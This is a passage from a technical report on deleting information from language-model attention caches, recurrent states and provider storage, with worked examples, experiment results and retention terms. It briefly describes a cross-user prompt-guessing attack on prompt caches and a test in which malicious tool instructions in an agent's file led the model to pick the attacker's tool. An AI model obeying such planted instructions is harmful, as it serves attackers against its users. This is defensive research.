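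On Qwen3.5-9B, the method identified influential tokens better than the earlier FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. The method requires the original text, so it cannot explain a saved state whose text is gone. The replaced tokens also still take up their positions in the text, so the comparison run does not produce the state the model would have had if those tokens had never been stored.

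### Projecting the state onto the vocabulary

When the text is gone, a researcher can still try to read the state. Koren and colleagues did this for a simplified Mamba layer trained to recall key–value pairs. Its state looked like random numbers. They multiplied it on one side by the matrices that turn tokens into queries, and on the other by the matrices that turn the model's output into tokens. In effect, this reads the state with every possible key at once and scores every possible value for each key.

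The result was a large table with a row for each possible value and a column for each possible key. Entries were high where the context had contained that key-value pair, and most others were close to zero. The researchers could therefore read the facts the layer had stored from the table, without training a probe.

The method worked because the model had one layer and each fact consisted of two tokens. In a hybrid with dozens of layers, the keys and values come from vectors that already mix many words, so a key may not correspond to any single token. The demonstration is good evidence for how a simple recurrent layer stores facts, but does not provide a way to list the contents of Kimi Linear's state.

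### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

Swapping can also work at the level of a single internal vector, a technique called activation patching. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied it to knowledge that a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters had learned in training. The model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". With Pelé's name in place of Jordan's, it answers "soccer". The researchers copied one vector at a time from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" returned:

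> effect = (p patched − p Pelé) / (p Jordan − p Pelé)

If the probability of "basketball" were 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.45 after the patch, the effect would be 0.5.

Averaged over 400 facts, the effect was strong at the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the later layers. Researchers had found the same pattern in transformers, so some methods for locating information carry over between the two designs.

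Sen Sharma and colleagues then edited facts by making a small change to one weight matrix, for example to make the model name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. Edits in many of the early and middle layers worked, even when the question was rephrased, and mostly left related facts unchanged. The best matrix to edit was not the one a reader would first pick from the patching results, so knowing where information has an effect is not enough to know where to change it. These edits also change the weights, so they are not a way to correct something one user said in a session.

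The researchers had less success adapting a common transformer experiment that blocks information from passing from one token to one later token. In an attention layer, this means setting one weight to zero. In Mamba, the convolution and the nonlinear function after it mix the earlier token with its neighbours before the state stores them, so its effect on one particular later token is hard to isolate. The researchers could only replace the token's contribution with an average value, which blocked its information from reaching any later token. They had to do this while the model was processing the text, before the token entered the state.

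## What a deployed service keeps between requests

The researchers in these experiments ran the models themselves, so they could copy or clear any store. A user of a commercial service can't do that and usually doesn't know which copies of a conversation exist. Some are in the application and some are on the provider's machines, and they may last for minutes or years.

### One conversation, from arrival to storage

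Suppose the physician from the earlier example uses an application that a hospital built on a provider's API, the interface through which other programs use a model. The physician enters the provisional pneumonia diagnosis. The application saves the message in its own database, adds it to the earlier turns, and sends the whole conversation to the provider.

The provider's server checks whether it has already saved the results of processing the request's opening text. If it has, it loads them, and the model runs prefill only on the rest. Generating the reply then adds to the attention cache and, in a hybrid model, changes the recurrent state.

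After the reply, the server can free the memory that held these arrays, keep the arrays there in case the conversation continues, or move them to other storage. Microsoft describes moving keys and values to storage attached to the GPU machine when memory is full, for some of the OpenAI models it hosts.

Freeing memory doesn't necessarily erase it. In one published version of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models, the function that clears recurrent memory always marks the slots as empty, but it sets the numbers in them to zero only if the calling program requests it. Otherwise, the old numbers stay in memory until something overwrites them. The model no longer uses them, but someone who copied the machine's memory could still recover them.

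The provider may also log the text to detect misuse. OpenAI states in its API data terms, as of 6 November 2026, that these logs can contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs. The provider may also save the reply so that the application can retrieve it later. After a single turn, the diagnosis could therefore be in the hospital's database, the provider's prompt cache, a stored response and a safety log.

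### A stateless model in a stateful service

Developers often call a language model stateless because it starts every request from the same weights and the same initial state. An assistant seems to remember earlier turns because the application resends them with each request. The service as a whole is stateful, since some part of it has to store those turns.

The provider, rather than the application, can store the text. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic introduced message threads on 2 November 2026, in which its server keeps the conversation and each request contains only the new messages. OpenAI similarly lets a request refer to a previous response. The model must still process the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input. An auditor who records only what the application sends would miss most of what the model processes.

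A prompt cache is different because it should change only the speed and price of a reply. If the server loads exactly the numbers that the model would otherwise recompute, the model's scores for the next token stay the same apart from rounding. Some proposed caches for hybrid models instead rebuild an approximate recurrent state from the last few hundred tokens. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that one such method reduced accuracy by 13% to 17% on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. On a server that used this method, the same request could get a different answer depending on whether the cache held a matching entry.

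Even an exact cache can leak information to other users, as in the prompt-guessing attack that Wu and colleagues studied. In its prompt caching guide as of 15 November 2026, OpenAI suggests that developers give each customer a separate cache key, which helps prevent such guessing between customers.

### Prefix caching and saved states

Prefix caching, the technique behind prompt caching, works only from the beginning of a text, because each cached entry depends on all the text before it.

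A typical server divides the attention cache into pages of 16 tokens. It labels each page with a hash, a short code computed from the page's content and the previous page's hash. Changing a word therefore changes the hashes of its page and all later pages, but the earlier pages still match, so the server can keep them and drop the rest.

A recurrent state can't be shortened in this way, because the update at each token overwrites the previous state. SemiAnalysis' *Recurrent state* explains that servers need separate slots for the state in use and the saved copy. With a single slot, continuing the request would overwrite the saved copy.

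The llama.cpp developers mention this limit in a code comment. The state of a model like Mamba can't be partly erased at the end of a text because the program doesn't keep the state for earlier tokens. If another program asks to remove the last 100 tokens, the function rejects the request and returns "false". But in the version described above, a request to remove a passage from the middle returns "true" and leaves the recurrent state unchanged, so that result doesn't confirm deletion.

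A hybrid model can reuse part of a text only if it has a saved state from exactly the point where reuse ends. vLLM, a leading open-source serving program, saves states at regular intervals. Wang and Wang give these intervals as 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B. At these intervals, one saved state takes up as much memory as the attention entries for the tokens in one interval.

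Suppose the physician's conversation is 3,000 tokens long and the diagnosis occupies tokens 1,001 to 1,020. The application deletes those 20 tokens and sends the edited text, which matches the original for only the first 1,000 tokens. The table shows what a server could reuse if it still had all its pages and saved states.

| Model | Saved states | Saved states that include the diagnosis | Tokens it can reuse |
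|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | None needed | None | 992 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 528; 1,056; 1,584; 2,112; 2,640 | The last four | 528 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 0 |

The four later Qwen states all come from text that contained the diagnosis, and clearing one would leave the other three. The edited conversation can't use any of them, but they remain until the server drops them.

### Saving states where conversations branch

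Regular spacing also wastes computation. In four sets of requests, including ordinary chats and coding sessions, Wang and Wang found that 2% to 8% of reusable tokens came after the last saved state for Qwen3.5-9B, and 6% to 20% for Falcon-H1-7B. They also found that 79% to 100% of reusable tokens belonged to openings that ended at the boundary of an earlier turn, so a server can predict where it will need a saved state.

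Saving a state at a chosen token boundary normally means splitting the prefill, because a pass through the model leaves only the state after its last token. FrontierReplay avoids the split by logging the inputs to the recurrent layers over a window of up to 1,024 tokens. After the pass, it recomputes only the recurrent updates up to the boundary. For Qwen3.5-9B, this takes about 4 microseconds per token, compared with 54 for ordinary prefill. The recomputed state was bit-for-bit identical to the state from an uninterrupted prefill, so it reflects every token up to the boundary.

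The log is another temporary copy of information about the text. For Qwen3.5-9B, it takes up 363 KiB per token, much more than the text itself.

States saved at turn boundaries would be convenient for deletion, since people usually delete whole messages. A state saved just before the physician's message would be a clean starting point for reprocessing the later messages. But each saved state takes up 49 MiB for Qwen3.5-9B and 67 MiB for Falcon-H1-7B, and a 32 GiB cache budget has room for only 105 to 208 of them. FrontierReplay first drops states whose attention entries are gone, then older states that a later one in the same conversation has replaced. It is therefore likely to drop the clean state before the states that include the diagnosis. This order is sensible for speed, because the next turn starts from the newest state, but it makes deletion harder.

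### How long providers keep each copy

The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's main published API terms as of the dates shown, all in November 2026. These terms may not apply to the companies' consumer apps.

| What the provider keeps | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | For GPT-5.6 and later, at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer chooses; at most 24 hours (15 November) | At least 5 minutes, or 1 hour if the developer chooses (22 November) |
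| Stored conversations | Responses: at least 30 days by default; conversation objects: until deleted (6 November) | Message threads: up to 1 hour after last use; Managed Agents transcripts: until deleted (10 November) |
| Compacted context | Nothing if the developer turns storage off (6 November) | Nothing; the server returns it to the application (10 November) |
| Prompts and replies kept for safety | Usually up to 30 days (6 November) | None by default for most models; at least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models (24 November); up to 2 years if flagged (10 November) |

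OpenAI says its prompt cache stores keys and values, not the tokens themselves. This gives the text limited protection, because Luo and colleagues reconstructed text from a cache using the model's weights, which the provider has. OpenAI may encrypt the keys and values and keep them in storage attached to the GPU machine. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Anthropic keeps its cached keys and values only in memory and deletes them "promptly, though not immediately" after the minimum lifetime. The document gives no maximum lifetime.

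An undated Google Cloud guide gives a five-minute lifetime, renewed at each use, for the Anthropic Claude models that Google Cloud hosts. These terms don't cover Google's own Gemini models.

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shorter version. OpenAI, in an undated guide, describes its version as encrypted and not meant for people to read. This version carries forward information from the earlier turns, so it may contain the diagnosis. A developer can't read it to check, and can't cut the diagnosis out. It is safer to discard the compacted version and make a new one from the edited text.

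How long a service keeps long-term memory depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the memory tool for developers stores its notes on the developer's side, so the developer controls how long they last. Claude Tag brings Anthropic's assistant into Slack channels. During its beta, according to undated Anthropic documentation, the service keeps transcripts and memory until someone deletes them. Removing single facts from such memory is a separate problem, because a system may have summarised or combined them.

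### What a zero-retention agreement covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement for eligible business customers. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promises not to retain their prompts or responses after processing a request. It excludes their content from its abuse logs and keeps response storage off, even if a request is set to turn it on.

OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) agreement still allows some data to be kept. The prompt cache is an explicit exception, so encrypted keys and values can remain for up to 24 hours. Some older models offer a choice of cache settings, and ZDR customers using them get the shorter, memory-only setting by default. This setting typically keeps entries for 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and never for more than an hour. The agreement doesn't cover features that have to store data, such as conversation objects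 and uploaded files, and OpenAI doesn't block ZDR customers from using them. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Data that a request sends to a third party's server is subject to that party's terms.

Anthropic similarly promises not to keep prompts or responses in durable storage ("at rest") after it returns the reply, though cached keys and values can stay in memory for a while. Its agreement doesn't cover message threads, but Anthropic keeps those only in memory. Even with an agreement, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

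Neither company's agreement covers ordinary consumer accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agreement did not apply to Free, Plus, Go and Pro users.

Retention also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of 24 November 2026, requires at least 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and five related models, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models without this retention for internal business applications. Without this exception, a hospital with an ordinary ZDR agreement would have to accept the 30 days to use Fable 5.2. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice.

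### What a delete button reaches

If the physician deletes the conversation in the hospital's application, which copies are deleted depends first on how the hospital's developers built it. They can delete the text from their own database, but if they also stored the conversation with OpenAI as a conversation object, that copy remains until the application deletes it separately. For its older Assistants API, OpenAI removes objects 30 days after the customer deletes them.

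Deletion is better documented for chats in the providers' own apps. In an undated statement about The New York Times' demands for its data, OpenAI said it removes deleted chats from ChatGPT Team, Enterprise and Edu within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic applies an organization's retention period to chats in Claude's app, unless a user deletes them sooner.

Some actions in Claude Tag look like deletion but aren't. Restarting a session archives the old one. Deleting the first message of a Slack thread before anyone has replied closes the session, but Anthropic states that an archived session keeps its full transcript.

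OpenAI and Anthropic both state that customers can't clear the prompt cache manually, so entries stay until they expire. Deleting text from a conversation stops new requests from matching the entries that include that text, but the entries remain in the cache. They then expire on schedule, unless another copy of the unedited conversation is still in use and keeps renewing them.

Deletion is also a poor way to control safety logs. The main control OpenAI describes is an agreement that keeps content out of the logs. For most of its API, OpenAI lists a 30-day retention period and doesn't say that a user can shorten it by deleting content. Anthropic sets a fixed minimum retention period for the Fable and Mythos models and states no exception for conversations that a user deletes.

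OpenAI's caching guide and Anthropic's retention terms refer to the keys and values of an attention cache but don't mention recurrent states. If the companies' models have only attention layers, nothing is missing, but neither company's terms specify whether they do. A service that runs a hybrid model has to save recurrent states to reuse a prefix exactly, and a promise to delete keys and values would not, as worded, cover those states.

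## Removing a passage from an attention cache

A passage still affects the model's answers after a program deletes its entries from the attention cache. The cache has a separate entry for every token, so the program can find and delete the passage's entries, and no token processed afterward can attend to them. But the entries for the tokens that followed the passage remain, and the model computed them while it could attend to the passage.

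### Why later entries depend on the passage

The text consists of the prefix, the passage, and the suffix, which is everything after the passage. A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prefix entries are the same with or without the passage. Prefix caching relies on the same fact. Removing the passage therefore leaves the prefix entries valid, but not the suffix entries.

Suppose each part is a single token, which the model represents by one number: 2 for the prefix, 8 for the passage and 5 for the suffix. For each token, the first layer averages the numbers up to and including that token's, then adds the average to the token's own number. The suffix token becomes 5 + (2 + 8 + 5)/3 = 10. Without the passage, it would have become 5 + (2 + 5)/2 = 8.5. The second layer computes the suffix token's key and value from the 10 and stores them. If a program later drops the passage's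 entries, the suffix token's stored key and value are still based on 10.

Dropping a passage also moves the suffix to earlier positions. Most current models mark a token's position by rotating its key, so a program can easily correct this by rotating the stored keys to their new positions, without running the model again. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the error that remains after this correction. They changed a passage in the middle of a long text and compared the old suffix entries with those from a fresh run on the new text. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. For values, which have no position to correct, the similarity was 0.68 to 0.75 just after the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the suffix. For corrected keys, it was 0.90 to 0.94 just after the edit and above 0.99 at the far end. The contamination is therefore strongest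 near the passage, but some reaches the end of the text.

### What the later entries contain

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) showed that small changes a passage causes in the vectors of later tokens can affect the answer more than the passage's own cache entries. In one test, the context included a rule that an assistant may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". After the model had processed the text with a pending order, Li changed the status to "shipped" in the cache. On a scale from 0 (the model acts on the old status) to 1 (it acts on the new one), replacing only the entries for the status scored −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B, while recomputing everything after the status scored 1.

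The model had already computed its decision during prefill and stored it mainly in the entries for later punctuation marks and line breaks. Copying the eight most influential of these entries from one run into another moved the second run's decision 74% to 79% of the way toward the first's. Copying eight random later entries moved it by 3.5% at most. However, when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, it read the status again, and replacing the status entries was enough to change the decision.

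A deletion can fail in the same way. If an assistant inferred from a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia that a patient needed antibiotics, that inference could remain in later cache entries after the diagnosis's own entries were deleted.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested removal more directly, using 600 short histories in which some facts change. In one, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien, and an update then names a different creator. The researchers removed access to the original record in several ways and asked which company had employed the original creator. With the record's entries hidden, three models still answered such historical questions correctly 74% to 82% of the time. Dropping the entries and correcting the positions made almost no difference. Accuracy fell to between 33% and 60% only when the researchers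 recomputed the later entries with the record hidden. In most of the histories, the right name also appeared elsewhere in the text, so some correct answers were to be expected even after recomputation. The drop of 20 to 41 points is a good measure of how much the later entries had contributed to accuracy.

### Recomputing the suffix

The exact remedy is to keep the prefix entries, discard everything after them, and run prefill again on the suffix. Apart from rounding, this produces the never-stored state. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, give the cost of the attention step. Each suffix token's query has to be compared with the keys of all P prefix tokens and of the suffix tokens up to and including itself. For a suffix of S tokens, the number of comparisons in each attention head is

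> (P + 1) + (P + 2) + … + (P + S) = S·P + S(S + 1)/2

The length of the passage does not appear in the formula. What matters is how much text follows it.

The table compares the computation needed to remove a 50-token passage from a 30,000-token context when the passage comes early, after the first 1,000 tokens, and when it comes late, with only 1,000 tokens after it. The last row shows the computation needed if only 50 new entries are computed in the early passage's place, as some less compute-intensive methods do.

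| What the model processes | New tokens | Comparisons per head |
|---|---|---|
| The suffix of the early passage | 28,950 | 448 million |
| The suffix of the late passage | 1,000 | 29 million |
| 50 replacement entries for the early passage | 50 | 51,275 |

Keeping the prefix entries saves almost nothing when the early passage is removed. Processing the whole edited text from the beginning would take 448.5 million comparisons, about 0.1% more. A layer's other work grows in proportion to the number of new tokens, so removing the early passage requires 29 times as much of that work as removing the late one.

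A single deletion is more manageable than it looks from these numbers. Recomputing the suffix never takes more compute than processing the edited text once, and the service has already processed a slightly longer version of that text. Recomputation becomes a serious problem for software agents that repeatedly revise a long context, and most of the methods that need less compute are meant for them.

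Exact removal can also take away something the remaining text needs. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one record reads "Duration = 12 hours", and the next changes the duration to 18 and says to use the earlier unit. When they deleted the first record and recomputed the rest, Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer, including the unit, to 3 of 60 such questions. It gave complete answers to 36 when they hid the record's cache entries without recomputing the rest, and to all 60 when they hid just the old number. The recomputed cache was correct for the edited text, which no longer contained the unit. Someone who deletes a passage may therefore have to reword what follows it.

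### Recomputing part of the suffix

*Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recomputes only the parts of the suffix that seem most relevant to the user's next question. In a controlled test, the researchers deleted one of two facts that had the same key in a long text. After 2% of the suffix was recomputed, five models answered correctly in 89.6% to 100% of 96 cases. Recomputing isolated tokens instead of whole stretches of text, with the same relevance scores and the same number of tokens, lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on two of the models.

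In the 30,000-token example, 2% of the suffix is 579 tokens. The other 28,371 entries would remain as the model computed them with the passage in context, and the 579 recomputed entries would still be partly contaminated, because the model attends to the old entries when it computes them. The choice of tokens also depends on the question, so the next question may need a different set. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as recovering answer quality.

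PatchKV recomputes the stretch right after the edit, where the entries change most, and a few distant blocks that received a lot of attention in the original run. Including the distant blocks raised the share of outputs that exactly matched those from a clean cache from 81–87% to 95–97%. The model could begin its reply 2.5 to 3.9 times sooner than with a full recomputation of the suffix.

### Learned replacement entries

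KVEraser leaves the whole suffix unchanged and replaces the passage's entries with new ones meant to cancel the passage's effect on everything after it. In the example with three numbers, the suffix token contributes 10 where it should contribute 8.5, so the replacement entry would have to contribute about −1.5. The arithmetic is less simple with real attention weights, which depend on all the entries together, so Li and colleagues train a network to find suitable entries.

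The network, called the eraser, is the language model itself with about 0.6% more weights. The program turns on the extra weights only while it builds the replacement entries. The eraser reads the prefix entries and the passage, and outputs one key and one value per layer and head for each position in the passage. Because the number of entries does not change, the suffix keeps its positions.

For training, the researchers first let the unmodified model answer a question about the text without the passage. They then adjusted the eraser so that the model, working from the edited cache, would give the same answer a₁, a₂, …, a_N. The quantity to minimise is

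> L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | edited cache, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer. Nothing in this formula compares the edited cache with a clean one.

Training began with 80,000 examples built from Wikipedia documents. The researchers inserted a 100-token passage into each document, choosing passages similar to the document itself. The model had to recall the text next to a given phrase. Some questions tested recall across the gap that the removal should leave, while others tested recall elsewhere in the document to penalise an eraser that damaged the cache. About 11,500 further examples covered three narrower tasks: removing one of two numbers stored under the same key, removing a misleading passage from a document, and removing malicious instructions from a file that tells an agent how to use its tools.

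The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three result columns are for the task with two numbers, at different text lengths. The last is for questions about documents from a collection not used to train the eraser. It includes only questions the model could answer without the misleading passage.

| Method | 1K tokens | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | Document questions |
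|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the suffix | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Drop the entries and correct positions | 0 | 0 | 3 | 78.9 |
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 5 | 14 | 51 | 64.4 |
| Recompute the 15% of the suffix after the passage | 22 | 31 | 29 | 86.5 |
| KVEraser | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

Dropping the entries damaged recall in general, so its scores of zero do not mean that the model kept revealing the deleted number. When Li and colleagues inspected the errors of their main model, Qwen3-8B, after this method, they found that it often gave the right number along with others that were neither the right one nor the deleted one.

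Recomputing 15% of the suffix worked poorly, which also seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' success in recomputing 2% on the same kind of task. The likely reason is that they chose which tokens to recompute after seeing the question, while the 15% was a fixed stretch. Recomputing a few tokens chosen this way can correct one answer without removing much of the passage's influence from the cache.

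On Qwen3-8B, KVEraser was nearly perfect on the two-number task from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Its running time rose by 29.6% over that range, while the time to recompute the suffix increased 17.6-fold. Results on the less artificial tasks were good but clearly short of exact removal. KVEraser failed on 94 of 822 document questions, and in about half of those failures the model answered from the passage KVEraser was supposed to have removed. In the test with malicious instructions, it failed in 14 of 100 cases, and in all 14 the model chose the attacker's tool. Recomputing the suffix did better on both tasks but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the document questions and 10.7 times as long on the tool test.

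Li and colleagues say that KVEraser aims to match behaviour. The suffix entries still reflect the passage, and so do the replacement entries, because the eraser computes them from it. Someone with access to the cache might be able to recover information about the passage from either set of entries, even when the model answers every test question as if it had never seen the passage. The experiments measured answers and did not look for such traces. This may be acceptable for an agent that has picked up an outdated search result, but it does not meet the request of a patient who wants a diagnosis deleted from the server.

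To use this method, an operator must also train an eraser for each model and already know where the passage is. Li and colleagues removed only one continuous passage per text, so the effect of several removals in a row is unknown.

### Telling the model to forget

Users of an assistant can't edit its cache, so they usually ask it to forget something. The request only adds new text to the end of the context and leaves all the earlier entries unchanged. If the request quotes the unwanted text, it also puts a second copy in the cache, as the instruction to ignore a passage did in two of the three KVEraser tests.

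When given such an instruction, Qwen3-8B gave both numbers more often on the two-number task as the text got longer. On the document questions, it failed 625 of 822 times, most often by answering from the misleading passage. The researchers had selected passages known to mislead the model, so one would expect lower failure rates for ordinary passages.

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the ability more broadly, defining in-context forgetting as ignoring interfering information while still using the rest of the context, with no change to the weights. Its benchmark, ICF-Bench, has about 2,000 multi-turn conversations. Advanced models did well when there was nothing to forget and much worse when there was. Models with better memory were not better at forgetting, so the usual tests of long-context recall don't predict whether a model will follow a request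 to forget. The effect of a longer context varied by scenario. It also varied by model in the KVEraser results, where the instruction worked less well on longer texts for Qwen3-8B but better for Llama-3.1-8B.

Earlier work had suggested the same. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read many successive values for the same keys and had to report the latest ones. Telling them to forget the earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The instruction also shifted their errors toward values that appeared just before it, as if it had drawn attention to that part of the text.

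In Li's experiments with the changed order status, adding a line with the new value led the model to the right decision almost every time. A more forceful instruction to disregard the earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the right decision to 0.81. A physician would therefore probably do better to write that tests have ruled out pneumonia than to tell the assistant to forget the diagnosis. However, that sentence mentions pneumonia again and corrects the record without deleting anything from it.

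Some newer models follow instructions to forget more often, but none does so reliably. ForgetBench, an undated leaderboard, uses rephrased questions and role-play to test whether models reveal information they were given and then told to forget. Scores for forgetting ranged from 50.0 out of 100 for GPT 5.5 to 82.9 for Claude Fable 5. Other AI models did the grading, and the page gives few details of the method, so small differences between models mean little. Even a perfect score would show only that the model had not revealed the information. Ramesh also tested instructions to forget, along with masking, on Kimi Linear, whose recurrent state is another place the information can remain.

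### Memories built from separate blocks

All of these methods start from a cache whose entries depend on everything before them. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) introduces SMem, a model without this dependence. SMem divides the context into blocks of 64 tokens, and an encoder processes each block without access to the others. The encoder produces one vector per token, which the model stores and never changes. A second network, the reader, generates text by attending to the tokens of the current block and the stored vectors of all earlier blocks.

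No block's vectors contain information from another block, so a program can delete a block by dropping its 64 vectors. The remaining memory is then identical to what it would have been if the encoder had never processed that block. This follows from which tokens can attend to which, so it holds for any weights and needs no retesting for each new model. However, later blocks keep their original positions, so the memory has a gap and differs slightly from the state after reading the prefix and suffix with nothing between them.

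Wang and Liu tested how deletion affects a model's answers. They hid a random key and value in ordinary web text, asked for the value, and then deleted the block that contained it. They did this for 40 combinations of model, text length and distance between the hidden item and the question. Before deletion, the models gave the right value in 3% to 82% of trials across combinations. After deletion, no combination had more than one right answer in 384. Deleting a neighbouring block instead changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so the effect was specific to the block containing the item.

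A separate experiment shows why a model may still give the right answer after an exact deletion. Small pilot models learned to fill in rare words that appeared elsewhere in the text, with about 60% accuracy. Deleting all other blocks that contained the word reduced accuracy to about 36%.

| Source of the ability | Share of the 60% |
|---|---|
| Memory of other blocks, which deletion removed | 23 points |
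| Memory of the block containing the gap | 18 points |
| The weights and the visible words of that block | 19 points |

Unlike the full-size models, these pilot models could also read the stored vectors of the current block, so only the general point carries over, not the exact split. A model that had never processed the deleted blocks would also have answered correctly about 36% of the time, so an auditor who expected the score to fall to zero would wrongly conclude that the deletion had failed.

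Deletion is also fast. With 512 blocks, or about 33,000 tokens, deleting a block and generating the next token was at least 8.5 times as fast as recomputing the suffix in an ordinary transformer. With 4,096 blocks, it was up to 452 times as fast. These figures don't measure the quality of answers at such lengths, and the models had trained on texts of only 1,024 tokens.

However, the model can no longer use earlier blocks to interpret a new one when it stores it. If one block names a patient and the next says that "she" has a fever, the encoder processes the second block without access to the name, and the reader has to connect the two later. Wang and Liu measured the effect of this restriction in models that had no reader to compensate. Predictions got worse overall, and on average they worsened 8.8 times as much for less common words that had already appeared in an earlier block.

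The full design, which includes the reader, recovers most of this. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than that of a transformer of the same size that used the same older method of marking positions. Compared with a transformer that rotates its keys to mark positions, as most current models do, SMem's perplexity was 7% to 9% higher. Adding rotation to SMem closed 29% to 59% of that gap.

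Deletion also works in whole blocks. A 50-token passage often begins in one block and ends in the next, so the program has to re-encode the remaining words of both blocks. That still takes far less computation than recomputing a suffix of 28,950 tokens. The larger obstacle is that developers have to train a model this way from the start and can't convert an existing transformer. The largest model that Wang and Liu trained has 1.5 billion parameters.

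## Removing a statement from a recurrent state

A recurrent layer adds every token to the same matrix, so a program can't remove a statement by deleting specific entries. It also can't easily run the updates backward, because a recurrent update has no inverse that is easy to compute (Liou, Nover and colleagues, *ReplaySSM*, 2026). A program can instead subtract the statement's contribution to the present state, or restore a state saved before the statement and reprocess the text that followed it.

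Ramesh compared these approaches, mainly on Kimi Linear. Subtraction might avoid reprocessing the later text. Li and colleagues developed learned cache editing for attention caches with the same aim. In every model Ramesh tested, subtraction failed to produce the state the model would have had if it had never stored the statement, while replay produced that state exactly.

### Subtracting a saved difference

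Suppose an operator runs the model on the physician's conversation twice, once with the pneumonia statement and once without it, and saves the difference between the two recurrent states right after the statement. Ramesh calls this difference a receipt. When the physician later asks for deletion, the operator subtracts the receipt from the current state.

In a toy version, the state is a single number, 2 with the statement and 1 without it, so the receipt is 1. If the next token adds 5 in both runs, the states become 7 and 6, and subtracting the receipt from 7 correctly gives 6. In Ramesh's example, however, the next token adds 1 in the run with the statement and nothing in the run without it, so the final states are 3 and 1. Subtracting the receipt from 3 gives 2, but the state without the statement is 1.

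The same token can add different amounts to the state because each layer computes its keys, values and decay factors from vectors that the layers below have already changed. If the physician asks the assistant to "summarize the case", the model processes the request with a state that the diagnosis has shaped, even though the request doesn't mention pneumonia. The operator saved the receipt before the request arrived, so the receipt can't include this effect.

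### The condition for an exact result

The recurrent layers of current language models all update their state in the form

> Mₜ = AₜMₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where A determines what happens to the old contents and b is the new content. Both come from the current token's vector. Let a plus sign mark the run with the statement and a minus sign the run without it, and let Δ be the difference M⁺ − M⁻. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

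> Δₜ = A⁺ₜΔₜ₋₁ + Fₜ
>
> Fₜ = (A⁺ₜ − A⁻ₜ)M⁻ₜ₋₁ + (b⁺ₜ − b⁻ₜ)

The term A⁺ₜΔₜ₋₁ is the old difference after the token's update has acted on it. F, which Ramesh calls forcing, is the new difference that this token creates. It is zero if the token has the same A and b in both runs.

Applying this equation to every later token splits the final difference into two parts. The first is the receipt carried forward through all the later updates, a process Ramesh calls transport. The second is the sum of the forcing terms, each carried forward through the updates that came after it. Subtracting the transported receipt removes only the first part, so the result is the never-stored state if and only if the second part is zero.

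The differences between what later tokens add in the two runs can sum to zero even when none is zero. In the toy example, suppose one more token adds nothing in the run with the statement and 1 in the run without it. The states are now 3 and 2, and subtracting the receipt from 3 gives the correct 2. Different keys and values in the two runs therefore don't prove that subtraction fails, so Ramesh had to measure the remaining error directly.

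Computing the forcing requires running the model without the statement, and that run already produces the never-stored state. An operator can therefore use the criterion to understand when subtraction works, but not to avoid recomputation. The criterion also applies only to updates of this form, so it doesn't cover designs like Titans when their memory is a network with several layers.

### Which update rules allow which correction

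The update rule determines how a program must transport the receipt. If a layer only adds new content, A leaves the old contents unchanged, so the receipt doesn't change either. If the layer also applies decay, each row of the receipt shrinks by its own factor, so the program only needs to keep a running product of each row's decay factors.

The delta rule mixes the rows, so the program has to apply each later token's full update to the receipt, in order. Suppose the receipt is (1, 0), and a later token halves both rows and has key (1, 1)/√2 and β = ½. The decay leaves (½, 0). The delta rule then reads the value stored under the key, ½ × 1/√2 ≈ 0.354, and erases half of it along the key. This subtracts 1/8 from both rows and leaves (3/8, −1/8). Decay alone would leave the second row at 0, so a record of the decay isn't enough to produce the −1/8.

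| Update rule | Layers that use it | What to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Adding only | Linear attention | The receipt as saved |
| Decay, then adding | Mamba-2, Falcon-H1's recurrent part | The receipt multiplied by the accumulated decay |
| Delta rule, with or without decay | DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention, RWKV-7 | The receipt after every later update has acted on it |

Each correction is exact only if the forcing terms also cancel.

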